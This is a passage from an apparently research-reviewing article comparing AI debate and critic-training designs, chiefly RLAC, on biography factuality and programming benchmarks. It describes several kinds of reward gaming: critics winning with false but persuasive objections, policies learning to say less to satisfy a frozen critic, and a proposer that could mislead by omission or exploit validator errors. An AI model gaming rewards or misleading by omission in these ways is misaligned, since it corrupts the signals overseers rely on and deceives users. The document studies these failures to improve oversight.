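| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check of every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that checked every claim. With four-sentence biographies it used 4.4 times fewer, since there was less to check. Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment three times with a four-billion-parameter model. On average, 83.1% of claims were correct with RLAC and 79.3% with the other method.

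RLAC's gain over the fixed reward model may be overstated. The test measured the share of correct claims with FactScore, a tool that looks up claims in Wikipedia, and RLAC's validator used the same tool during training. If the proposer had learned to write claims that FactScore wrongly accepts, the test would have counted them as correct. The method that checked every claim had the same advantage, but the reward model did not.

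The programming results provide more independent evidence, because the benchmarks have their own tests. In these tasks, the critic proposes an input on which it expects the program to fail. One program had to resize a grid of pixels and fill only the new area with empty pixels, but it erased the whole picture. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty grid, where the mistake makes no difference. The trained critic proposed enlarging a grid of filled pixels, which exposes the mistake.

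RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct across nine benchmark results from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests reached 55.9, and training with a reward model reached 55.3. RLAC trained on about 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the method with fixed tests used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million tests. Most of this 97.5% reduction in tests comes from training on fewer problems. RLAC ran about 96 tests per problem instead of 360. Tests take little compute to run, though, and Wu and colleagues consider the endless number of possible tests the main difficulty in programming.

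The training problems had no official solutions, so the validator compared the program's output with that of a reference program, which a language model had written and which had passed the existing tests. A critic could exploit this by finding inputs on which the reference program is wrong or which the task doesn't define clearly. Such inputs can make a correct program look faulty, and the critic would earn reward for finding them. Wu and colleagues got almost the same average, 56.5, when GPT-4o, a model from a different family, wrote the reference programs. The result therefore doesn't depend on errors that the policy shares with its own model family, but both sets of reference programs had passed the same imperfect tests.

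### Does the critic have to train?

Wu and colleagues also ran RLAC with a frozen critic. In the biography task, 82.5% of the four-billion-parameter model's claims were then correct, slightly more than the 81.7% it reached with a trained critic. It achieved this partly by saying less. The number of correct claims per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas with a trained critic it rose to 21.6. The model had learned to avoid the kinds of claim that the frozen critic disputed. A precision score alone rewards this, even though it makes the biographies less informative.

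On programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the proposer adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This supports Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The effect on the final programs is much less certain. The model solved 92.1% of HumanEval's 164 problems with a frozen critic and 93.3% with a trained one, a difference of two problems.

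The validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its decisions with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7%, just below the model's starting 61.9%.

### A false objection in each design

The designs differ most in what happens when a critic makes a false but persuasive objection.

| Design | What determines the reward or label | Where the truth comes from | Effect of a false but persuasive objection |
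|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a frozen judge | The judge's votes | No outside source | The critic earns reward, and such objections become more common |
| Lang and colleagues | Average of four weak models | True labels for half the data | It may spoil a label, but the debater gains nothing |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Answer key and verifier's score | A known answer to every problem | No critic; a persuasive wrong solution lowers the helpful prover's reward |
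| Wu and colleagues | Outside validator | Wikipedia or a reference program | The critic earns nothing unless the validator is also wrong |

RLAC deals with the problem most directly, because its critic only has to recognise errors and doesn't have to persuade anyone. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained on the right answers learned to recognise errors but was slow to lead the judge to the right verdict. Like prover–estimator debate, RLAC reduces a large question to one small claim, which something outside the debate then settles.

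In RLAC's biography task, the critic earns a reward only by identifying a false claim in the text. In Wells and colleagues' runs, the critic won by calling correct solutions incomplete, and that charge would earn nothing under this rule. But the rule also excludes many true objections. A critic that noticed a serious omission, such as a politician's criminal conviction, would earn nothing either. The proposer could then learn to mislead by leaving things out, and the validator would find every remaining sentence true.

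### Tasks without labels or validators

The three designs differ in how much ground truth they need. Lang and colleagues' method needs true labels for a sample of questions that resembles the rest. This could work when experts can label only some cases, but it becomes doubtful when the unlabelled questions are harder. Kirchner and colleagues' main method needs an answer to every training problem, although the variant in which only the verifier is given the answers shows that the prover could train on problems without them. RLAC needs a way to check one small part of the task, but not a correct answer to the whole task.

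None of these is available for much of the work that debate is supposed to help with, such as writing maintainable code. A judge can use Wikipedia to check a date of birth, but not to decide whether a summary gives a fair impression of a long report or whether a proposed experiment would answer the question it was designed for. A new research result may have no reference to check it against.

A developer could combine the approaches by using a validator to check quotations, calculations and failing inputs, and a judge to assess everything else. The critic would no longer gain from false objections that the validator can check. It would then have an incentive to shift to objections that only the judge can assess, such as the charge that a solution is incomplete, so the judge would still need protection against false objections of that kind.
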